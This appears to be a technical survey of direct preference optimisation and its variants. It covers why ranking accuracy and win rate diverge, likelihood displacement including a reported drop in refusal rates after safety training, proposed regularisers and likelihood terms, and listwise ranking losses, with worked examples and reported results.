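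This is Theorem 4.1 in Chen and colleagues, who write the reference gap with the opposite sign. The loss can therefore fall a long way while the ranking stays the same. Suppose half the pairs start with a gap of −50 and half with a gap of +50, and training raises every gap by 20. At β = 0.1, the average loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13, but ranking accuracy stays at 50%.

IPO can reach zero loss while the model still ranks a pair in the wrong order. At β = 0.1, its target is an improvement of 5, so a pair that starts at −10 has zero loss at −5, and any further progress towards the right order increases the loss.

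The theorem locates the threshold but doesn't show whether training reaches it. To find out, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, three times each, and tracked 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had been corrected when the validation loss was lowest. If 54% of pairs start out wrong, as is typical for this dataset, correcting a tenth of them raises accuracy by about five percentage points, minus any loss from pairs that switch from right to wrong. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

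Wrong orders persist for two reasons. First, training has to close the whole negative gap between the two responses under the reference model, and the gradient weakens as that gap shrinks. Second, developers use validation loss to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep, and this loss starts rising while most of the gap remains. The pairs that were hardest to correct had much longer responses than the easy ones, which fits the first reason because gaps between long texts tend to be large. The easy pairs also had clearer labels.

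### Is absolute order a fair test of DPO?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective is ill-formulated to produce high ranking accuracy. This is well supported as a description of what DPO does, but it is less clear that DPO has failed at its own task of relative improvement. Wills and colleagues, who judge DPO by relative accuracy, cite the 2024 paper for the point that relative order doesn't imply absolute order.

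The training runs illustrate the difference. For pairs that stayed in the wrong order throughout training, the loss still fell steadily and the relative score difference grew, so these pairs count as successes under relative accuracy.

The paper argues that DPO directly optimises ranking accuracy, and supports this with a proposition that if the reference model already ranks a pair correctly and the loss on that pair is at most 0.6, the trained policy ranks it correctly too. But a loss below 0.69 only means that the policy has a larger margin in favour of the preferred response than the reference model does, and increasing the margin of a correctly ranked pair can't make the ranking wrong. The proposition would therefore hold for any method that guarantees only improvement over the reference.

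### Measurements on newer models

Later studies of Llama 3 and Mistral models also report absolute order. They find that the models rank from about 55% to above 80% of pairs correctly, depending on how the study scores a response.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest successor to the 2024 measurements. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback. The trained model assigned the preferred response the higher whole-response probability in 55.9% of the evaluation pairs.

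They then tested a direct remedy called HyPO, which replaces δ_ref with zero whenever it is negative. (Yang and colleagues used the same change as a baseline.) With otherwise identical settings, HyPO ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly. This was a real improvement, but about 40% of the pairs were still in the wrong order, so the negative margin seems to account for only a modest part of the error. The rest could come from length, noisy labels, or preferences that the model didn't learn to generalise. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that when the label is wrong and the reference model is right, HyPO pushes the model harder towards the mistake than DPO does.

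Deng and colleagues report higher numbers in their paper on AMaPO, the method that gives misranked pairs a larger margin. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B, which was fine-tuned before preference training. RM-Bench tests whether a model can make fine distinctions between responses. In its easy pairs the better response also has the better style, in its normal pairs the styles match, and in its hard pairs the better response has the worse style.

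| Method | UltraFeedback | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64.7% | 91.6% | 57.4% | 15.0% |
| SimPO | 78.1% | 87.5% | 60.2% | 23.3% |
| AMaPO | 77.3% | 87.8% | 62.6% | 25.4% |

With the official instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B as the starting point, the UltraFeedback figures were 79.2%, 84.5% and 84.0%.

These accuracies depend on which score is used to rank the responses. Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy by whole-response probability, but say that for most methods the sign of the method's own score gives the same answer. The two measures aren't equivalent for SimPO and AMaPO, which divide by length. Yuan and colleagues found that a Llama-3-8B model trained with SimPO still had about 45% of UltraFeedback's training pairs in the wrong order by whole-response probability, which is an accuracy of about 55%, compared with 78.1% in the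 table. The checkpoints and pairs differ, but per-token scoring is the most likely reason for such a large gap. The same caution applies to the accuracies of 72% to 79% that Mohri and Zhong report for DPO, SimPO and SA-DPO on UltraFeedback.

The RM-Bench results are more worrying than DPO's average accuracy of 54.6% over the three difficulty levels suggests. If a model ranked purely by style, its easy and hard accuracies would add up to 100%. They add up to 107% for DPO and 113% for AMaPO. When style and quality conflict, the trained models usually rank by style. They do so in 85% of the hard pairs after DPO and in about 75% after AMaPO, whose better margins help a little.

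Yang and colleagues counted the pairs on which the two accuracies disagree, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct with deliberately damaged reference models. These pairs have improved on the reference but remain in the wrong order, so a developer who logged only relative accuracy would count them as correct. Their share is zero at the start, rises as pairs begin to improve, and falls as some reach the correct order. Under DPO many pairs never reach it, while under CPO, their own method with an added margin, the share drops quickly.

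### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Developers usually care more about win rate, which depends on what the model writes, than about how it scores text others wrote. Chen and colleagues compared the two measures during one epoch of DPO on Pythia 2.8B. At each checkpoint they generated 500 responses to training prompts and had GPT-4 judge them against the reference model's.

Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the weights had moved far enough from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on test data was still falling then, so a developer tracking only the loss and ranking accuracy would not have known that the answers were getting worse.

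A second experiment varied the pull of the reference model directly. The loss was

−log σ(β(δ − γδ_ref)),

which is DPO at γ = 1 and ignores the reference at γ = 0. (In Cho's notation γ is β_ref/β.) Across nine models with γ between 0 and 2, the two measures moved in the same direction when γ was 1.25 or more. Chen and colleagues suggest that a policy far from the reference has widened the score differences at the expense of abilities it acquired in pretraining. That is plausible, but they call it speculation. Both experiments use a single small model, and a win rate from 500 comparisons has a standard error of about two points.

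Results on larger models are mixed. When Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with AMaPO at several values of β, ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together, peaking near β = 3. AMaPO's loss contains no reference model, so the two measures can agree even when the loss does not explicitly keep the trained model close to one. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that HyPO had higher ranking accuracy than DPO and won 55.9% of direct comparisons with it.

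Across methods, higher ranking accuracy does not always come with a higher win rate. AlphaDPO had the highest average RM-Bench accuracy of the four methods that Deng and colleagues compared on Mistral-7B, 58.4% against 56.5% for SimPO. But its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.2%, lower than SimPO's 21.5%.

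## What a correct order leaves undetermined

Ranking accuracy and relative accuracy depend only on the difference between two scores, and so do the losses, apart from added terms such as SLiC-HF's supervised term. Adding the same number to both log-probabilities therefore leaves the accuracies and the rest of the loss unchanged. In the running example, training moved the log-probabilities from −60 and −50 to −58 and −52. A policy that gave the two responses log-probabilities of −65 and −59 would have the same gap of −6 and, at β = 0.1, the same DPO loss of 0.51. But the preferred response would be 1/148 as likely as under the reference model, instead of 7 times as likely. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination.

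### How the preferred response loses probability

The loss doesn't favour the lower pair of values. Its derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal and opposite, so if training could move each one separately, the preferred response would rise as fast as the other fell. But both depend on the same parameters. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small training step changes them in proportion to

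log π(y_w|x): |g_w|² − g_w·g_l

log π(y_l|x): g_w·g_l − |g_l|².

The gap grows by |g_w − g_l|², which is never negative. The preferred response still loses probability whenever g_w·g_l exceeds |g_w|². This happens when the two gradients point in similar enough directions and the dispreferred response has the longer one. If g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2 and the cosine between them is 0.8, the preferred response's log-probability changes by −0.6 and the other's by −2.4.

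The average log-probability of the preferred responses can fall along with the loss, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs, far longer than anyone would train in practice. The average gap between preferred and rejected responses widened from 11.7 to 128.6, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3.

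Whether displacement does harm depends on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues call it benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To isolate the two kinds, they trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each response was one token. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred response's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

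| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred token | Notable gainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "No", "Never", "Maybe", variants of "Sure" |

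The first and fourth rows are harmless because their variants differ only in capitalisation or a leading space. In the other rows, the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, and some of the probability went to tokens that mean the opposite.

A small example shows how that can happen. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, and a token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. Suppose the token vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes", where the first coordinate measures how affirmative a token is. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text's vector along the difference between their vectors, (1, 0), the affirmative direction. A step of length 1 changes the logits by −1, −2 and +2. If the probabilities started at 85%, 5% and 10%, they become 30%, less than 1% and 70%. "No" is now 46 times as likely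 as "Never", up from 17 times, so the ranking has improved, but the most likely token has changed from "No" to "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the positions of each response. The score is

H_w·H_l − |H_w|²,

which has the same form as the gradient condition above. They trained on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs chosen by score, and the higher the score, the further the preferred responses fell. With low-scoring pairs the preferred responses gained probability. Edit distance, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, predicted nothing useful.

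### When refusals became rarer

The most serious case came from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two responses to each prompt, and labelled refusals as preferred. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

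For more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, so most pairs resembled "No" against "Never". A reward model chose the better refusal, but its choices don't explain the result, because choosing at random gave similar results. Training only on pairs with two refusals, or only on pairs with none, also reduced refusals. Training on just the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores increased them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more reduced refusals again, so the remedy requires discarding most of the data.

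An update that moves probability off a few texts changes the model's behaviour because it also changes the probabilities of many responses that nobody labelled. The few texts alone could not account for the change, because each is so improbable that removing all its probability frees almost nothing for other responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) observed directly that a training step on one pair also raised the likelihood of paraphrases of the preferred response.

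Researchers disagree about what causes displacement. Ren and Sutherland proposed a squeezing effect in 2024, in which lowering the probability of an unlikely response shifts most of that probability to whatever output was already most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this pattern in Pythia-410M, along with falling probabilities for both the preferred and rejected responses. Razin and colleagues object that in the linear model Ren and Sutherland analysed, the upward push on the preferred response always outweighs the squeezing, so squeezing alone can't explain displacement. Their own explanation depends on the model's internal vectors changing during training.

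Displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, where many answers are acceptable. In *AIPO* (2024), a DPO variant improved a model's performance even though the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. Displacement is more likely to do harm in mathematics, because few responses are correct and almost any displacement moves probability to wrong ones.

### Restoring the full regulariser

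Guo and colleagues trace the underdetermination to how DPO uses its data. Their argument starts by splitting the logistic loss in two. On one pair,

log(1 + e^(−u)) = −u/2 + log(e^(u/2) + e^(−u/2)).

The first part, the optimiser, pushes the preferred response up and the other down with constant force. The second, the regulariser, has the same value at u and −u, so it doesn't depend on which response was preferred. It is smallest at u = 0, where the gap in log-probability between the two responses is the same under the policy as under the reference.

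Averaged over all pairs of responses and all annotators, the optimiser becomes

−β · E[s(y) log π(y|x)],

where s(y) is the response's average win probability minus one half. The regulariser becomes an average over pairs of responses, with no preferences in it. Guo and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in computing the regulariser only on labelled pairs. More exactly, both parts ignore an equal shift of the labelled responses, since s averages to zero over them. But only the regulariser can be extended to unlabelled responses without anyone having to judge them.

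Once the regulariser covers every response, shifting both scores in a labelled pair downwards changes them relative to all the others and raises the penalty. Guo and colleagues prove that at the optimum, if there is one, the ratio π/π_ref equals some constant C for every response that is unlabelled or tied, is above C for responses that win more than they lose, and is below C for those that lose more than they win. With a single labelled pair, the preferred response therefore has the largest ratio. Since the ratios average to 1 when weighted by the reference probabilities, the largest must be above 1, so the preferred response ends up more likely than under the reference.

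Summing over every response is infeasible, so the practical method, PRO, groups all the unlabelled ones into a single "hyper response" whose probability is 1 minus the labelled total. PRO-P, the version for pairs, amounts to DPO with extra comparisons in which each labelled response ties with the hyper response. For the running pair at β = 0.1, if the two responses and the hyper response carry equal weight, the optimum is −52.4 for the preferred response and −57.6 for the other, whereas DPO has no finite optimum for a pair with one label.

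PRO fixes the probabilities of the labelled responses, but because it bundles the rest together, it fixes only their total probability and not how that total is divided. Guo and colleagues argue that the fixed total stops the probability of any one unlabelled response from growing indefinitely. For whole responses, though, that total is almost exactly 1, so a single bad response could in principle have nearly all of it.

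Their experiments are encouraging. When they trained Pythia-6.9B on HH-RLHF, DPO's answers grew much longer and its win rate fell as training went on, while PRO's stayed steady. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and each method at its best β, PRO-P scored 20.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 against 18.4% for DPO, a difference within sampling error. The gap was larger on IFEval, which tests how well models follow explicit instructions, with PRO-P at 29.0% and DPO at 19.2%.

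Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, reach a similar diagnosis from the reward objective. Like *C2-DPO*, they derive the DPO loss from a version of that objective that penalises movement only on labelled responses, so moving probability to an unlabelled response costs nothing. If the best unlabelled response has reward r_max, the optimum for a labelled one is

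π/π_ref = exp(−1 + (r − r_max)/β).

This is at most 1/e, or 37%, whenever some unlabelled response is at least as good, which is nearly always true. A severely displaced policy can therefore be optimal for a problem that leads to the same loss, but this doesn't show that training will find it.

Their remedy, SquaredPO, divides each response's DPO score by π/π_ref. In their experiments, it reduced displacement and performed competitively with DPO. The new loss changes when both log-probabilities shift equally, but it doesn't favour higher ones. In the running example at β = 0.1, it is 0.20 at −58 and −52 and practically zero at −65 and −59. SquaredPO may help because its loss reaches zero so soon, which stops the updates.

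### Adding a likelihood term

A simpler remedy is to reward the preferred response's probability directly, by adding

−(α/length) · log π(y_w|x)

to the DPO loss. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, did this for school mathematics problems. They sampled solutions from Llama-2-70B-Chat and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. One round of training gave these accuracies on the GSM8K test set:

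| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| Supervised training on the correct solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO with the likelihood term (α = 1) | 73.1% |

Plain DPO lowered the probability of correct solutions and DPO with the extra term raised it, though the gap between correct and incorrect solutions widened in both cases. Supervised training alone raised the probability of incorrect solutions almost as much as that of correct ones. Starting DPO from a model already trained this way didn't help (60.3%), so the term has to be applied during preference training.

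One reason is that the likelihood term's weight on the preferred log-probability stays constant as the score difference grows. For a 100-token solution at β = 0.1, that weight is 0.01, while DPO's starts at 0.05 and falls below 0.01 once the score difference passes 2.2.

That persistence is also a drawback, because the term trains the model to imitate the preferred response however narrowly it won, and has no target at which to stop. Guo and colleagues warn that this may compromise the original aim of training on preferences. The best weight for the term also varies a great deal between tasks. Yuan and colleagues tried five values between 0.01 and 0.5 for a chat model and got the best AlpacaEval 2 result at 0.03, a small fraction of what Pang and colleagues used. In the refusal experiments, the term kept refusals from dropping but raised them less than filtering the data did.

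*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a run with such a term in which the preferred responses' rewards stayed between −0.07 and 0.05, while the dispreferred ones' fell to −14.2. The study had no run without the term, so its results can't show how much of the stability came from the term.

### The case for win rate

All these remedies control the probability of labelled responses, but users see the responses the model generates. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) argues that preference data justify only one kind of evaluation, a form of win rate. The paper sets two conditions for any evaluation. First, if the model always gives one response and its opponent always gives another, the model's score must rise with the probability that annotators prefer its response. Second, responses must count in proportion to how often they occur, so a model that behaves like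 one model 30% of the time and like another 70% of the time must get the weighted average of their scores. The same holds for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

Any model is a mixture of models that always give the same response, so the two conditions together force the form

E[h(p(y ≻ y₀))],

where y comes from the model, y₀ from the opponent, and h is an increasing function. With h(p) = p this is the ordinary win rate. Ranking accuracy fails the second condition, because it weights pairs by their frequency in a dataset, and the model may almost never produce those responses.

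The proof is sound, but most of the argument depends on the second condition. This condition rules out any evaluation that measures variety or a model's worst answers, since neither is an average over single responses. The choice of h can also change which model ranks higher. A model that wins 99% of the time on half its prompts and 20% on the rest has a win rate of 59.5%, just below a model that wins 60% everywhere. If h is the log-odds, the first model scores far higher.

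DPO's optimum is a good policy by this standard, given the KL penalty, but lowering the DPO loss before reaching it may not raise the win rate. One reason is that DPO trains on fixed data. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer A to B, and everyone dislikes C. The reference gives A 60% of the time, B 40% and C almost never, so the dataset compares only A with B. At β = 1, a policy that gives A 9% of the time, B 1% and C 90% has a DPO loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for the reference, even though it usually gives the answer everyone dislikes.

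The problem remains even with fresh data. In another of Zhang and Ranganath's examples, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and each comparison pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy.

| | First policy | Second policy |
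|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C | 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 |
| DPO loss (β = 1) | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Win rate against the reference | 69% | 71% |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The first policy has the lower loss, yet it is worse on both quantities that the reward objective trades off. The second policy almost never produces C, which is good for users, but its scores imply that 97% of annotators prefer B to C when only 60% do. The DPO loss penalises this exaggeration because it measures how well a policy's scores predict annotators' choices, so a policy can give better answers and still have a higher loss.

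Optimising win rate directly avoids this mismatch, but training can fall well short of the optimum. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8B by reinforcement learning on several forms of win rate, including the usual two-stage route, with a separate model as the judge. The two-stage route fell well short of the win rate its optimum would have reached, and replacing the learned reward with the true judge made the result worse. In 19 of 72 combinations of dataset, objective, judge and β, the trained model had a win rate below 50% against the model it started from. How far a run had reduced its training loss predicted the final win rate better than the choice of objective did. DPO came close to its expected win rate when β was large. These results come from one small model and one reinforcement learning algorithm, so the shortfall may not always be this severe.

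### Text the model writes itself

If a dataset compared every possible response, the score differences would determine the policy, because the probabilities have to sum to 1. A typical dataset has only two responses per prompt. How the probabilities of all the other responses change during training depends on the network and can't be derived from the ranking description.

A policy that ranks every pair of responses correctly can still have a lower win rate than one that misranks a pair. In the three-response example, A wins 87% of the time against the reference, B 50% and C 41%. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 ranks all three pairs correctly and has a win rate of 60%. One that gives them 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06 misranks B and C but has a win rate of 83%. Ranking accuracy counts each pair once, while win rate depends on how much probability the best response receives.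 This helps explain why Chen and colleagues saw the two measures diverge as the policy moved further from the reference.

When the pairs are sampled from the model being trained, the ranked responses resemble what users will read, but only at the start of training. In the refusal experiments, both responses in each pair came from the model about to be trained, and after training it often complied with requests it had refused in both responses.

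## Ranking more than two responses

Many preference datasets have more than two responses per prompt. UltraFeedback has four, and the developers of InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner, collected rankings of several responses at once. This saves effort because annotators read the prompt only once, as Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) point out in *LiPO*. DPO needs pairs, though, and *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) describes two common ways to get them. InstructGPT's developers used every pair in each ranking, while many academic studies keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. With eight responses, the first approach yields 28 pairs and the second yields one.

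### Every pair in the list

RRHF, a method that Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *RRHF*, applies a pairwise loss to all the pairs. If p_i is the average log-probability per token of response i, the ranking loss is

Σ max(0, p_i − p_j), summed over the pairs in which j has the higher reward.

RRHF's ranking loss uses no reference model and no margin. An earlier method for summarisation used a margin that grew with the distance between two responses in the ranking, but Yuan and colleagues got good results without one and found the margin slow to tune. Without a margin, a policy that gave every response the same score would have zero ranking loss. RRHF also has a supervised loss on the best response, which pushes the policy away from such ties.

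On Anthropic's dialogue data, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RRHF reached an average reward of −0.96, compared with −1.03 for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, and −0.97 for picking the best of four samples from the untrained model. Yuan and colleagues therefore describe RRHF as learning to imitate best-of-n sampling. Human judges saw little difference between PPO and another version of RRHF, which had 27 wins, 25 losses and 48 ties.

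### The likelihood of a whole ranking

An all-pairs loss treats the pairs as independent judgements, which they aren't. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, the third comparison follows from the other two. The Plackett-Luce model instead assigns a probability to the whole ranking. It assumes that the annotator picks the best response from the list with probability proportional to e^reward, removes it, picks the best of the rest, and so on. With scores s₁ to s_K in ranked order, the probability of the ranking is the product, for k from 1 to K − 1, of

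e^(s_k) / (e^(s_k) + … + e^(s_K)).

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking the responses in that order is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. With two responses, only one factor remains, e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)) = σ(s₁ − s₂). Its negative logarithm is DPO's logistic loss. DPO's score also works for longer lists, because β log Z(x) cancels from each factor as it does within a pair.

Search researchers call the negative log-likelihood of this model ListMLE. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) arrived at the same formula in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* by repeatedly contrasting the best remaining response with all those ranked below it. Their method, PRO (unrelated to the PRO of Guo and colleagues), scores responses by average log-probability per token and adds a supervised loss on the best response.

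The Plackett-Luce model implies the Bradley-Terry model for each pair, so if it describes the annotators correctly, ListMLE and the all-pairs logistic loss recover the same scores from unlimited data. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, argue that the all-pairs loss is less efficient because it ignores the information in the ranking as a whole. The two losses also push on the responses differently. For four responses with equal scores, the downhill forces are:

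| Loss | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, all pairs | 1.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| Plackett-Luce | 0.75 | 0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |

The Plackett-Luce loss pushes the last response down harder than it pushes the first one up, because the last response loses at every stage. With eight responses the forces are 0.88 on the first and −1.72 on the last.

PRO can also use grades from a reward model. At each stage it multiplies a lower response's score by the reward gap between that response and the best one remaining. This is meant to push much worse responses down harder, but a large gap can weaken the push instead. For a gap g and an average log-probability s, the downward push is proportional to g·e^(gs), which eventually shrinks as g grows because s is negative. At s = −1, the push is strongest at a gap of 1 and less than half as strong at a gap of 3.

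Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's preference pairs and scored the answers with a separate reward model. PRO scored 55.4 and DPO 52.8. With a third response from Alpaca, a weak model, PRO scored 58.7 and DPO 59.3. With one from ChatGPT instead, PRO scored 68.0 and DPO 64.1. Since DPO gained 11 points from ChatGPT's answers, much of the benefit probably came from better text rather than from the longer ranking.

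### Weighting pairs by what a swap would change

Plackett-Luce uses only the order of the responses. Liu and colleagues object that it treats three responses with grades of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 exactly like three with grades of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Their method, LiPO-λ, takes its weights from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of search results. For responses with grades ψ between 0 and 1,

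DCG = Σ (2^ψ − 1) / log₂(1 + position),

where the position comes from sorting the responses by the model's current scores. The numerator is the gain. Dividing by the logarithm multiplies it by 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third.

Suppose A, B and C have grades of 1, 0.5 and 0, and therefore gains of 1, 0.41 and 0. If the model ranks them B, A, C, the DCG is 0.41 + 0.63 = 1.05. Swapping A and B would raise it to 1.26, the maximum. The weight of a pair is the size of the change that a swap would cause:

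Δ = |difference in gain| × |difference in discount|.

| Model's current order | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| B, A, C | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| C, B, A | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The pair A and C has the largest weight when they are at opposite ends of the list, but the pair A and B has slightly more when B is wrongly ranked first. LiPO-λ multiplies each pair's logistic loss by its Δ, so the size of the pair's gradient also depends on the difference between the two scores. If B, A and C have scores of 1, 0 and −1, the misordered pair, A and B, accounts for 73% of the total gradient magnitude, compared with 65% if all pairs had equal weight. The grades can have a much larger effect. When the model's order is correct, the weights for grades of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 are about 40 to 60 times smaller than those for 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01.

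*Language Chain in Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses a variant in which the discount depends on how far apart two responses are in the list, which gives neighbours more weight. For the correct order A, B, C, the weights become 0.22 for A and B, 0.13 for A and C, and 0.15 for B and C, so the pair A and C now counts least.

### Differentiable versions of the metric

Normalised DCG (NDCG) divides DCG by its maximum, so a perfect order scores 1. It changes only when two responses swap places, so it is a step function like the ranking error. LiPO-λ avoids this problem by keeping the logistic loss and using the metric only for weights. Other methods smooth the metric itself.

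The simplest option, ApproxNDCG, replaces each response's position with

1 + Σ σ(α(s_i − s_j)), summed over the other responses i.

A response that scores far above response j adds nearly 1 to j's position, and one that scores far below it adds almost nothing. For scores of 1, 0 and −1, the positions are 1.39, 2 and 2.61 at α = 1, and almost exactly 1, 2 and 3 at α = 25.

*Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024; since retitled *Permutative Preference Alignment*) smooths the sorting step. A sort can be written as a matrix of zeros and ones that shows which response goes in which position. The paper's method, OPO, uses fractions instead, so a position can hold 70% of one response and 30% of another, and a temperature controls how close the fractions are to 0 or 1. OPO also rescales the matrix so that each response's shares add up to 1. Without this rescaling, the trained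 model's win rate against the starting model fell from 64.3% to 57.3%.

Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (now titled *Holistic Utility Preference Learning*), build the matrix from a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons between neighbours. An ordinary network either swaps two neighbours or leaves them in place, whereas theirs blends their scores. With a steepness setting of 1, for example, scores of 0 and 0.2 become 0.14 and 0.06. The scores are average log-probabilities with a margin that grows with the distance between two ranks. They justify the method by arguing that existing losses don't optimise win rate, but NDCG isn't win rate either, and they acknowledge that the relationship between the two is unexplored.

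As Zhao and colleagues lowered the temperature, their loss approached true NDCG, but the models tended to get worse. They suggest this is because an exact metric forces an order on responses of nearly equal quality and has flat stretches that provide no gradient.

### LiPO's experiments in 2024

Liu and colleagues compared seven losses on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's dialogues. For each prompt they sampled eight responses from a supervised T5 model with 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter reward model compared every pair, and each response's grade was its average win probability. The pairwise baselines used all the pairs. The table shows win rates against the datasets' target texts, judged by the same reward model and by PaLM 2, a separate language model.

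| Loss | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, all pairs | 87.2% | 67.2% | 89.7% | 42.1% |
| Logistic, all pairs | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett-Luce | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

PaLM 2's judgements are better evidence than the reward model's scores, because the reward model was also used to grade the responses and select the checkpoints. LiPO-λ leads the all-pairs logistic loss in PaLM 2's judgements by 3.1 points on dialogue and 1.2 on summaries, though the 95% intervals for summaries overlap. Human raters chose LiPO-λ's summary as the best of three 40% of the time, against 19% for the all-pairs loss and 16% for Plackett-Luce. On dialogue the shares were 27%, 20% and 20%. Losses that fitted each grade separately, without comparing responses, did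 far worse.

Most methods improved when the lists grew beyond two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as the lists got longer. A third test used OpenAssistant, where people had ranked three responses to each prompt. LiPO-λ scored 27.1% and the all-pairs loss 25.5%, a difference of only two or three answers across the 155 validation prompts.

Zhao and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on lists of eight responses. Using only the best and worst gave a win rate of 74.8% against the starting model on AlpacaEval. Comparing the best response with each of the others gave 86.7%, LiPO's weights gave 86.1% and OPO gave 87.5%. Using the extra responses mattered far more than how the loss combined them.

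### Findings from 2025 and 2026

However, more pairs don't always help. Tang and Feng had a reward model rank responses to UltraFeedback prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these rankings. A "top two" ranking identifies the best and second-best of five responses and leaves the other three unordered.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
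| DPO | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO on all pairs implied by the top two | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% |
| Plackett-Luce, top two | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| Mallows, one pair | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% |
| Mallows, top two | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |

In the Mallows model, the chance of choosing a response falls by a constant factor for every response that ranks above it. The model's likelihood therefore depends on the number of misordered pairs, and Tang and Feng use a sigmoid in place of the step function that counts each pair. On a single pair, this smoothed ranking error beats DPO on two of the three measures, which means much of the improvement in the last row doesn't come from the longer list. The length-controlled scores hardly differ from DPO's, which suggests that longer answers explain part of the gain in raw win rate.

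Ranking more of the five responses did little to improve the win rate. The Mallows method's raw win rate was 51.2% when it used only the best response, 53.0% with the top two, 52.6% with the top three and 51.1% with the full order, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower ranks are hard to judge and mostly add noise.

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, tested the effect of noise using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With clean UltraFeedback rankings, Plackett-Luce scored 0.362 and DPO 0.316 on Qwen3-8B, but DPO was slightly ahead on Qwen3-0.6B, 0.298 to 0.288. When they moved a worse response into first place in every training ranking, the Qwen3-8B scores fell to 0.103 for Plackett-Luce and 0.039 for DPO.

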